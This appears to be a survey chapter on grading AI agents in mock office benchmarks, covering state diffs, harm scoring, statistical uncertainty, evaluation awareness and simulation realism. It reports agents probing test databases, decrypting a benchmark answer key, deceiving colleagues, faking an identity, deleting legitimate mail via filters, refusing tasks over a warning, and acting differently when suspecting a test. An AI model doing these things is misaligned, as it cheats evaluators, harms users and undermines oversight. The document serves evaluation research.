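In ClawsBench, the agent runs under a user account that cannot read the task files or databases. All six models explored the test software at some point, but Li and colleagues observed no successful bypass in the 7,224 trials. Agents that tried to reach the databases directly went on to complete their tasks through the normal interface, so the researchers consider the attempts opportunistic rather than hostile.

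It is safer to keep the answers off the agent's machine. *DreamBench-SWE* keeps its reference solutions and hidden answers out of the agent's container. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other AI agents, also stops the agent's container before starting the environment that holds the test cases. The test cases use no records that were available during the building phase.

Testers also close network access, partly because benchmark tasks and answers are often public, as WorkBench's have been since 2024, and an agent with web search may find them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that leaked answers on the web account for at least part of the high scores of agents that research questions online, and recommends testing such agents in a closed environment. In an office test, a closed network also prevents an agent's emails from reaching real people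 and keeps changes on outside websites from affecting the result. If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness still needs a connection to it, but the agent's commands don't need to use that connection.

Testers can keep the grader's files out of an office benchmark until the agent has finished, but the mock service needs the inbox data while the agent works. They therefore have to store that data where only the service can read it, so that the agent sees a message only when it requests it from the service.

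## Grading by the change in the workspace

After a trial, the tester has two snapshots of the workspace, one from before the agent started and one from after it stopped. The state diff lists the records added, deleted or changed between them. A grader can score the trial from this list without knowing what steps the agent took.

### State diffs and assertions

Pysklo and colleagues compute the diff for every table in Agent-Diff's databases. If T₀ is the table before the trial and T₁ the table after it, then

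added = records in T₁ whose identifier is not in T₀

deleted = records in T₀ whose identifier is not in T₁

changed = pairs (e, e′) with the same identifier, where e ≠ e′

A meeting that moves to Wednesday therefore appears once, as a changed record.

The task writer describes the expected diff in a list of assertions. Each one gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the record's fields and the number of records that should match. After deleting the misfiled file in the Box task about Argentina's economic crisis, the agent has to read the other copy and tag it if it mentions Argentina. Two assertions cover the deletion and the tag, roughly as follows:

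```
{"diff_type": "deleted", "entity": "files",
 "where": {"id": "misfiled-copy"}, "expected_count": 1}
{"diff_type": "updated", "entity": "files",
 "where": {"id": "correct-copy", "tags": "Latin_America"}, "expected_count": 1}
```

Neither assertion checks whether the agent read the file, because reading doesn't change the data. An agent that added the tag without opening the file would pass.

A check on the data can also test whether an agent followed a policy, if the policy affects what the agent writes. Malay and colleagues had experts write an average of 5.3 database queries for each EnterpriseOps-Gym task. In one task, the agent had to attach a help article to a customer's case. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for articles found by an automated search. The agent labelled the article "resolution", so a query that counted articles labelled "suggested" found none.

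### The no-unexplained-change rule

Under Agent-Diff's strictest rule, every change in the diff must match an assertion or involve only fields the task writer marked as ignored, such as the time of the last update. Any other change sets the task's score to zero.

For task i, let mᵢ be the number of assertions and hᵢ the number that hold. Let cᵢ be 1 if the diff contains no unexplained change and 0 if it does. Over n tasks,

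pass rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × [hᵢ = mᵢ]

weighted score = Σ cᵢhᵢ / Σ mᵢ

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks, and while reorganising a folder it also deletes an unrelated file:

| Task | Assertions | Assertions that hold | Points with the rule | Points without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a file | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Book a meeting | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
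| Reorganise a folder | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The weighted score is 4/15 (27%) with the rule and 12/15 (80%) without it. The pass rate is one in three either way, because the folder task would have failed even without the deletion.

The folder task carries two-thirds of the points, so the weighted score depends heavily on long tasks. The two measures can rank models differently. In Agent-Diff's February 2026 results without documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast had a slightly higher weighted score than Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 against 73.8) but passed 52% of the tasks, while Gemini passed 67%. The pass rate is more useful to someone who needs the whole job done. Malay and colleagues also prefer it, because an agent can pass many checks on easy setup steps and still fail the main part of the task.

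The rule's main advantage is that it catches damage nobody anticipated. When a ClawsBench task asked for a one-time inbox clean-up, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 filters that would send future emails from legitimate senders to the trash. A grader with a list of forbidden actions would catch this only if its writer had thought of filters. Under Agent-Diff's rule, each filter would be an unexplained addition.

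The rule can also fail good work. Suppose an agent moves a meeting by deleting the event and creating a new one. The diff contains a deletion and an addition instead of a change, so an assertion that expects a change fails and the rule sets the score to zero. The calendar looks right to its owner, although on a real service the guests might receive a cancellation and a second invitation. Task writers have to decide in advance whether to accept this result. Malay and colleagues limit the problem by designing each task to have a single correct final state, which the agent may reach in several ways.

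Pysklo and colleagues contrast their method with τ-bench, which they say doesn't check for changes to unrelated data. This seems to be a mistake, because an unrelated change would also alter the database hash that τ-bench compares with the reference solution's. Agent-Diff's method still has advantages over a hash. It shows which record is wrong, can ignore harmless fields and allows partial credit.

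### Measuring harm separately from success

ClawsBench scores its 24 safety tasks from −1 to 1, so that an agent that causes irreversible harm doesn't get the same score as one that does nothing. Irreversible harm, such as forwarding confidential data, brings the score below zero. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that finishes the task without a violation can score 1.

Li and colleagues report two rates from these scores. The unsafe-action rate is the share of safety trials that score below 0, and the safe-completion rate is the share that score at least 0.8. Without instructions, Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw had an unsafe-action rate of 0%, but its safe-completion rate was also 0% because it hardly acted. An average score would also hide this inaction, since one trial at 1 and one at −1 average to 0, the same as two trials in which the agent did nothing.

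The table shows the results on OpenClaw with both skill files and the general prompt, as of April 2026. The last column is the share of safety trials that fall into neither category, such as refusals and partly finished work.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe actions | Safe completions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% | 42% |
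| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% | 27% |

Among trials that ended in either an unsafe action or a safe completion, 15% were unsafe for GPT-5.4, 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32% for Opus and 47% for Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were therefore about equally safe when they did act.

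Li and colleagues find no consistent link between success and safety. Flash-Lite had the lowest success rate and tied for the most unsafe actions. Among the other five models, the more successful ones tended to act unsafely more often, but five models with wide margins of error can't establish a trend.

Their claim that the general prompt counteracts a rise in unsafe actions caused by skill files needs some care. For Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI, the unsafe-action rate was 0% with neither kind of instruction, 13% with the prompt alone, 48% with skill files alone and 33% with both. The evidence they cite is the interaction between the two:

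(33 − 48) − (13 − 0) = −28 points

Nearly half of this comes from the 13-point rise when the prompt gave otherwise uninformed agents enough information to act. The reduction that would matter to a user is the 15-point drop from 48% to 33%. Six pairings of model and harness had skill files and ran both with and without the prompt. The rate was lower with the prompt in four and higher in two, including Sonnet on OpenClaw, where it rose from 9% to 13%.

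The general prompt's safety rule, which is to ignore embedded instructions, can cause harm. In one task, a legal review prohibits amending client contracts until the clients have been notified. In one trial on Claude Code, Sonnet noticed an instruction to check the review, mistook it for an embedded instruction to ignore, and changed all five contracts. The database shows the changes, but only the transcript shows that the safety rule contributed to them.

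Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, handle harm by multiplication. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, including 161 service tasks such as scheduling and coordinating work across several apps. The score for each attempt is

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1

Robustness is the share of tools that the agent got working again after an artificial error. If no errors occur, robustness is 1 by definition, and an agent that does nothing scores β. Safety drops to 0 if the agent takes any of 125 forbidden actions, which are spread over 86 tasks, and good work can't make up for this. All violations score the same, however serious they are, and they score lower than doing nothing.

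EnterpriseOps-Gym includes 30 impossible tasks, which the agent should decline without leaving side effects. In each, a tool is missing, a policy forbids the request or something the task needs is unavailable. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort had the highest score, correctly declining 53.9% of these tasks. An agent that never acted would presumably pass nearly all of them, so this score also has to be read alongside success on ordinary tasks. GPT-5.2 at this setting completed only 21.9% of tasks overall, while Claude Opus 4.5 correctly declined 50.0% of the impossible tasks and completed 37.4% overall.

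### What two snapshots leave out

If an agent opens a colleague's salary review while looking for a meeting note, no record changes, so the diff is empty. The diff is also empty if the agent makes a confidential folder public and restores its permissions a minute later, even though someone could have downloaded the files in between.

Comparing snapshots also can't show whether the agent did things in the right order. A company may require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an address, but the final address is the same if the agent skips the check.

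To detect such problems, the grader needs a record of what happened during the trial. Ye and colleagues collect the agent's transcript, the services' request logs, and a snapshot of the final state. The service logs include requests that the transcript may miss, since an agent can run a script that makes many requests without printing them.

In April 2026, a plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that Claw-Eval's combined method detected. This supports using logs and fixed rules, but it doesn't test state diffs, because the comparison was with a judge. The 44% also covers only violations that the combined method found, so it doesn't measure how many both methods missed.

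In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They separated each agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the customer. They checked, for instance, whether the agent's writes followed company policy, whether its statements matched the data it had read, and whether it had taken the actions it reported to the customer.

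Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of customer service. With the runs with violations excluded, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of the tasks.

These figures probably overstate how often the agents did something seriously wrong. A success counted as corrupt if it failed any of six criteria, including whether the agent had answered every direct question. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested. The researchers examined 131 cases by hand, but the percentages come from the judge. The result applies to customer service, where much of the work is telling people things. In office tasks that mostly involve editing records, the final state probably captures more of what matters.

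### Matching calls and using a language-model judge

Another way to grade an agent is to compare its calls with an expected sequence, but this penalises valid alternatives. To find a meeting with Yuki, for example, one agent might search for the name while another lists the week's events. Pysklo and colleagues add that a matching sequence doesn't guarantee the intended change, since a correct call may fail.

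Call records are more reliable for checking prohibitions. An agent can find a meeting in many acceptable ways, but if a task forbids sharing a file outside the company, a single successful sharing request proves a violation, even if the agent later reverses it. Claw-Eval's forbidden-action rules work this way.

Checking calls or diffs isn't enough to fully assess an email's wording. An assertion can check the recipient and look for a phrase, but it can't reliably tell whether the message is polite or promises something the user didn't authorise. Searching for phrases is also error-prone. In EmailBench, 123 of the 258 programmatic checks look for particular text in the agent's answer. Singh and colleagues report that some of these checks were written as flexible patterns, but the grader searches for them as literal text, so it can reject a correct answer.

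A language-model judge can assess the wording, but it also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers on 91.5% of 970 checkpoints from GPT-5's runs on MCP-Persona. That is clearly better than the roughly 60% agreement a judge would get by failing every checkpoint, since GPT-5 passed only about 37% of them.

Errors on single checkpoints add up, however. MCP-Persona averages 5.6 checkpoints per task, so if errors were independent, the judge would misjudge at least one checkpoint in about 39% of tasks. Agreement was lower on email, where the judge and reviewers disagreed on 7 of 51 checkpoints (13.7%). One recurring error was penalising agents for reaching the right result with a different tool, which is also the main weakness of grading by matching tool calls.

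Wang and colleagues also graded some steps with programs that extract the actual changes to the data and pass them to a judge. Scores on this measure were higher than the ordinary checkpoint scores for seven of the 13 models and lower for six. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped the most, from 16.9 to 5.8. The choice of grader can therefore substantially change a model's score, but the gap doesn't show which measure is more accurate, because the two divide tasks into different steps.

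Many benchmarks combine programmatic checks with judges, and the rule for combining their scores can decide whether a task passes. EmailBench averages the two scores and passes a task at 0.5 or above, provided that every check marked critical passes. In one inbox task, all six programmatic checks passed although the agent ran out of steps before finishing. The judge gave it no credit, so the average was exactly 0.5. That was enough to pass, and the task failed only because the judge's check was marked critical.

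Singh and colleagues haven't compared their judge with human reviewers. The judge receives only a shortened record of the agent's calls, and it alone grades 43 of the 206 tasks.

The backend limits which of these methods a tester can use:

| Backend | State diff | Record of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mock service | Complete, because the tester owns the database | Complete, including reads |
| Emulated service | Only if the emulator maintains a separate state, which may contain errors | Complete, but the responses are invented |
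| Replayed backend | None for the agent's changes | Complete, but valid calls may have no recorded response |
| Live service | Usually limited to records that a script can read through the API | The harness's log, plus the service's own log if the tester can access it |

A language-model judge works with any backend because it needs only a transcript. The no-unexplained-change rule suits mocks best. On a live account, an automatic notification or a colleague's edit would also count as an unexplained change, and the agent would score zero for something it didn't do.

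### How certain is a score?

Each success rate in ClawsBench comes from about 100 trials, five on each of 20 ordinary tasks, but the 95% intervals are still wide. Opus 4.6 scored 63%, with an interval of 42% to 82%, and GPT-5.4 scored 53%, with an interval of 34% to 72%.

The intervals are wide because repeated trials of one task tend to have the same result. Across all 44 tasks, Opus on OpenClaw passed 22 in at least 60% of trials and failed 16 in every trial, with the other six in between. Li and colleagues therefore treat each task, rather than each trial, as one observation. They average the results of each task's trials, draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and compute the mean. They repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

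The standard formula for the margin of error on a success rate p from n independent results gives similar numbers:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.63, the margin is about 9 points for n = 100 trials and 21 points for n = 20 tasks. The published interval is about 20 points either way, so running five trials per task instead of one added little evidence about how Opus would do on other tasks of this kind. Halving the margin would take about 80 tasks, and running more trials of the same 20 would hardly reduce it.

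Repeated trials are still needed to measure consistency and identify which tasks cause trouble. Li and colleagues ran 30 trials per task in a pilot study to check whether five were enough. They drew ten trials for each task, split them into two groups of five and measured how well the groups agreed. They report reliabilities of 0.93 for success and 0.84 for unsafe actions, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

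However, these figures use a standard correction to estimate the reliability of all ten trials, while the main experiment used five. If R is the corrected figure, the reliability of five trials is R/(2 − R), or about 0.87 for success and 0.73 for unsafe actions. Five trials are therefore a rather rough guide to which tasks provoke unsafe behaviour.

A ranking may still be possible when the intervals overlap. All the models attempted the same tasks, so the researchers could compare each pair task by task, which removes some of the variation in difficulty. Six models make 15 pairs, so three measures give 45 comparisons. If the models were all equally good, about two comparisons would still appear significant at the usual 5% threshold.

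Li and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons with a method that requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. The 24-point gap in success between Opus and Flash-Lite had a p-value of 0.006, so even that gap didn't meet the standard. The top five models are only 10 points apart. They may differ, but 20 tasks are too few to rank them.

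The safety results are just as uncertain. The interval for the rate of unsafe actions runs from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 8% to 40% for Opus. GPT-5.4 may well be safer in this setup, but the difference wasn't significant after the correction.

Other benchmarks report only part of the uncertainty. Ye and colleagues found that scores on Claw-Eval's 161 service tasks typically varied by 1.2 points when agents repeated the same tasks, and concluded that this was much smaller than the gaps between models. That figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, for which the formula above gives a margin of about 8 points at a pass rate near 60%.

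By contrast, EmailBench's intervals reflect the choice of tasks, putting Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 33.5% between about 27% and 40%. But EmailBench ran each model only once, so it can't show how much scores would vary between runs.

The way a benchmark combines repeated trials can also change the result. In Claw-Eval's main results from April 2026, Opus 4.6 passed the highest share of tasks in all three trials, 70.4%, while Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 81.4%. When Ye and colleagues added artificial errors to the services, the share of tasks that agents passed at least once in three trials barely changed, but the share they passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points.

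## When the agent recognises a test environment

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A small oversight in the workspace can trigger it. A grader can record that an agent left a confidential file alone, but cannot tell whether the agent would have done the same in an account it believed was real. The effect of evaluation awareness on a score ranges from none to a large distortion.

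### What gives a workspace away

Some clues are in the data. A contact called "Test User" or an address ending in example.com suggests that the account is made up. The Slack access token that GLM-5 found in ClawsBench was `xoxb-mock-bot-token`, and the Slack address was `http://localhost:9002`, which points to the agent's own machine instead of Slack's servers.

Other clues come from how the workspace behaves. Every message in the inbox may have arrived in the same minute, or a service that normally requires a login may let anyone in. Tools can also break familiar conventions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes tests of two models by government bodies from nine participants, including Singapore, Japan and the UK. The testers used only simulated tools, to avoid real-world effects. Their imitation of GitHub's search didn't accept common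 syntax such as `user:dev_user`, but the agents often used it because it works on the real site. A fault like this can lower a score even if the agent never suspects a test.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) measured how often agents voice suspicion in a simulated company with Slack messages and calendars, where five agents staff a project on behalf of different employees. Across 70 runs with seven models in November 2026, 90 of the 350 agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Another 38 (11%) noticed only how the simulation worked, usually that its clock moved forward with every tool call.

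The rate varied from 74% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 2% for Kimi K3. Models may differ in how readily they identify the same workspace as a test, or some may just mention the possibility more often.

A first automated search for remarks that treat the world as constructed picked out 3,768 sentences, but 62% of them were false positives. For example, it picked out "I'm event-driven", which an agent that starts work when a message arrives could accurately say in a real office too.

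### The warning that stopped GPT-5.4

ClawsBench includes a warning that "Authentication is disabled" and that requests will not go to Google's services. GPT-5.4 refused 39 trials on OpenClaw because of this warning, but carried on despite it on Codex. In one refusal, it explained that it had no real access to the user's Gmail or Calendar and "shouldn't pretend to update anything". Li and colleagues report that its average score was 0.80 on Codex and 0.10 on OpenClaw.

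The refusals were defensible, because the warning was true. They also don't show that GPT-5.4 suspected a test, since a badly configured program would have justified the same response. Either way, they distort both of the benchmark's main figures. Let q be the share of trials that the agent refuses because of the warning, and let s and u be its success rate and unsafe-action rate in the other trials. If the refusals affect ordinary and safety tasks equally, then

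recorded success rate = (1 − q) × s

recorded unsafe-action rate = (1 − q) × u

If an agent succeeds in 60% of the trials it attempts (s) and behaves unsafely in 10% (u), but refuses a fifth of all trials, its measured rates are 48% and 8%, which make it look less capable and safer than it is.

On OpenClaw with full instructions, GPT-5.4 had a published success rate of 53% and an unsafe-action rate of 7%, from about 220 trials. If all 39 refusals came from those trials, q would be 0.18 and the corrected rates would be about 64% and 8.5%. GPT-5.4 would then match Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 63% and still have the lowest unsafe-action rate of the six models. The correction would be smaller if some refusals came from trials without instructions.

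The Codex results are consistent with this. With full instructions, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 59% of the ordinary tasks on Codex and acted unsafely in about 10% of the safety trials. Both figures are higher than on OpenClaw, but differences this small could be due to chance or to other features of the harness.

### Separating the task from the environment

A tester can remove some clues, such as a warning or a token's name, but others are part of the task. The UK AI Security Institute examined the two kinds separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research.

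They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which a language model plays the user and writes the tools' responses. To make it more realistic, they inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and built a version that imitates its tools and instructions. They then collected three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
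| The same tasks, summarised and run again | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Sensitive | Simulated |

If a model can tell real runs of ordinary tasks from simulated ones, it is detecting the test from the environment. If it can't, but still recognises the sabotage tests, it is more likely detecting them from the task.

Souly and colleagues showed each model a pair of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance (50%). But every model tested this way rated the sabotage tests as more test-like than real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The pattern was similar when models judged one transcript at a time.

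The comparison is flawed because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged its own simulated runs, so differences in style could have helped or misled the judging model. Still, the result suggests that a good simulation can hide most clues in the environment while leaving those in the task visible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaving, awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is.

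An agent is unlikely to suspect a test when asked to move a meeting. But one ClawsBench document contains an instruction to send a summary of a leadership meeting to an outside auditor who wasn't invited, and the tester can't remove that clue without removing the test. Souly and colleagues point out that such suspicion matters less if agents encounter similar tasks in real use, because they would then be suspicious there too. This argument applies to some office tests, since phishing emails are common, but it is weaker for elaborate scenarios that rarely occur.

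The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. However, when Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

### Recognising a test when asked

In an OpenAI study of simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable ordinary benchmarks are. The benchmarks included coding, mathematics and attempts to provoke misbehaviour. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each was an evaluation or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning during the runs for signs that it recognised a test.

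| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

Most of the cues in the detector's reasoning were obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. Some of its errors on real conversations were understandable, because the users were testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

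Simulated deployments, which continue real conversations with a new response, stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. The detector therefore labelled at most about 14% of these runs as evaluations. This supports building tests from real material, but none of the traditional tests was an office benchmark, so their 98.9–100% range may not apply to a detailed mock inbox.

Detecting a test when asked is also different from acting on it. The detector had the whole transcript and a direct question, while the working agent had a task to finish. In one group of tests, the detector recognised at least 98.9% of the runs as tests, but GPT-5.2 had reasoned about oversight in only 0.84% of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model about an interaction doesn't reveal whether it recognised the evaluation while answering.

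*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. An agent can recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it. It can also act on a suspicion it never states, so runs without a stated suspicion are hard to interpret. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* illustrates the problem with a model that voices awareness in 20% of runs, which leaves open how far anyone can trust the other 80%.

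### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The strongest evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter how much the model suspects one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 2025 tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. It also reports that training a model on documents about how evaluations work made it score as safer, even though the model never mentioned a test. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, researchers located activity inside several models that corresponds to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it. This significantly changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models.

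Comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it did not provides weaker evidence. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but an obviously dangerous request could also have caused both the suspicion and the caution. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

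That run suggests why awareness doesn't always make a model safer. The model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the tester wants. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a test of its boundaries.

An agent may also reason that nothing in a simulation can cause harm. In the exercise by Seah and colleagues, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised the user to "use such simulations responsibly and ethically". In the English-language tests, the testers noticed at least two cases of an agent showing awareness of the simulation with one model and five with the other, out of 156 tasks each. The agent may have made its remark as an excuse afterwards, but if believing it was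 in a simulation affected its decision, the test made it look more dangerous than it would be in real use.

Other evidence suggests little or no effect, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence mixed overall. In *Trilemma*, two agents in each run know that their employee privately refuses to work with a certain colleague, and others press them for a reason. Among these agents, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test (83%) made false or misleading statements, compared with 66 of the 89 that voiced no awareness (74%).

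The data from Taraz and colleagues make a large drop in deception unlikely, but they do not rule out a sizeable rise, so the paper's conclusion that they rule out a large effect is too strong. The standard formula for the difference gives a range from about 6 points less deception to 23 points more, and the true uncertainty is greater because agents in the same run influence each other. Most of the suspicious agents also ran on two DeepSeek models, which deceived at similar rates whether or not they voiced suspicion.

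### Why safety claims are more exposed

Recognising a test doesn't give an agent an ability it lacks, such as finding a free hour across five calendars. It may make the agent try harder, but that doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), exam-like wording made the model GPT-OSS-20B write longer reasoning on mathematics problems without consistently improving its accuracy.

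A safety test measures what an agent chooses to do among actions it can already perform. An agent that can share a file can also decline to share it, so its belief about whether it is being tested could change the outcome even if its skill stays the same. Models also seem to notice safety tests more readily than tests of ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a comparison of matched tasks in which models were more sensitive to the safety evaluations.

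Safety claims usually rely on the absence of bad behaviour, but an agent that doesn't leak a file during a test may have refrained only because it recognised the test. An agent that books the right meeting has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested.

Recognising a test can also affect ability scores, as GPT-5.4's refusals show. An agent that recognises a particular benchmark may also look for the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes rare cases of this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-search questions. After failing to find an answer by searching, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was in and tried to decrypt the answer key. It succeeded twice and tried another 16 times. Testers can prevent this by keeping the answers where the agent can't access them, but it is much harder to control what the agent believes about the test.

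### Making tests more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two ways of making Petri's tests harder to recognise in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026). In critique refinement, the model running the test drafts four versions of each message or tool response. A second copy of the model under test criticises them and suggests changes over two rounds, then picks the version that looks most like real use. The other technique, DISH, puts the model under test inside a real harness such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tool descriptions match those in actual use.

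To measure realism, the researchers showed the model pairs of transcripts, one test and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the test transcript. A share of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding tasks | With DISH, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
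| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, and combining them on coding tasks helped more than either alone. But all four models still recognised most of the tests. Souly and colleagues came much closer to 50%, probably because they used ordinary tasks taken from real work, whereas these tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. The gains from critique refinement may be overstated, because copies of the same model suggested the changes, picked the versions and judged the finished transcripts.

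When critique refinement made the tests more realistic, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved worse, but GPT-5.5 behaved better. These changes can't be attributed to test awareness alone, because refinement also changed the scenarios. The refined tests were longer, more gradual and less blatant, and they sometimes strayed from the behaviour they were meant to test. Much of GPT-5.5's original misbehaviour consisted of drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the refined tests no longer created the crisis that had prompted those steps.

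For about the same cost, a tester could instead run a standard test of up to 235 turns rather than 30, with several attempts to provoke the model. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that this uncovered more misbehaviour, but in less realistic situations. The longer test is better for finding the worst a model might do, while critique refinement is better for checking whether good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

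Another approach is to begin with a real session and simulate only what follows. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares the realism of each original session with that of its continuation, to check whether the simulated part makes the whole less convincing. The real sessions used for comparison include some with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal which sessions are tests.

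Mock office services need simpler repairs first. Testers can give tokens and contacts ordinary names, spread message times over weeks, and remove warnings that the real service wouldn't show. They can then measure whether a remaining clue matters by running the same tasks with and without it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines the "safety validity gap" between two matched contexts, c₁ and c₂, as

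SVG = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

where S is a safety measure such as the unsafe-action rate. If an agent leaks files in 7% of trials with the authentication warning and 12% without it, the gap is 5 points. Testers should also report which condition was safer, because the formula discards the direction. They would need many tasks to measure a gap that small, probably far more than the 24 safety tasks in ClawsBench.

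## Whether results carry over to real services

An agent that passes 60% of its tasks in a mock inbox may pass more, fewer or different tasks in a real one. Running the same agent on the same tasks in both would test this directly. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for email, calendars, team chat or shared files. The nearest evidence comes from phone apps, customer service and comparisons between safety benchmarks.

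### The missing comparison

Li, Choe and colleagues had both real accounts and working agents for ClawsBench, but they used the accounts only to record responses and ran the agents only on the mocks. They acknowledge that they "cannot confirm that simpler mocks would produce different scores", so it is unknown whether their extra work on fidelity changed any result. Nobody has measured how scores on either kind of mock compare with scores on Gmail itself.

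*MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark on simulated services, has a similar limitation. Its developers matched their simulated Google Calendar to recordings from live accounts, but didn't compare the other services end to end with the real APIs. One obstacle they note is that a tester can't always reuse a task's exact identifiers on a live service. For example, an email address in the seed state may already belong to someone.

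DynamicMCPBench has both a live mode and a replay mode, so it could be used to compare the two. Kamiński and colleagues publish only replayed scores, but running both modes on the same days would show how many agents fail only because they took an unrecorded route.

Wang and colleagues compared MCP-Persona's simulated responses with real ones, and the ClawEnvKit paper argues that matching the interface is enough. Neither paper compares an agent's scores on simulated backends with its scores on real ones.

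### Simulated and real phones

Two groups have trained an agent in simulated phone apps and then tested it on real phones. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in a simulator with 28 apps. Its success rate on 256 simulated test tasks rose by 12.8 points. They also ran 59 of those tasks on a real device, where the improvement was 95.1% as large as in the simulator. They call this an existence proof rather than a comprehensive study.

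The 95.1% is the share of the improvement in the simulator that carries over to a phone. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 50% in a simulator and from 10% to 29% on a phone. Then 95% of the gain carries over (19 points out of 20), but the trained agent's success rate is still 21 points higher in the simulator than on the phone.

In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated apps from 1,570 recordings of people using real ones. To check each simulated app, they repeated the recorded actions in it and compared the displayed information, the intermediate effects and the final state with the recording. They then trained a model in the simulated apps and tested it on 100 matched tasks on real devices, where 94.0% of the gain from training carried over. When they relied on self-validation instead of the recordings, only 54.7% carried over.

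Fidelity differed less, with the simulators reproducing 91.1% of recorded workflows under the first kind of check and 79.1% under the second. A modest loss of fidelity may therefore greatly reduce transfer, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured fidelity on ten apps and transfer on 20 others.

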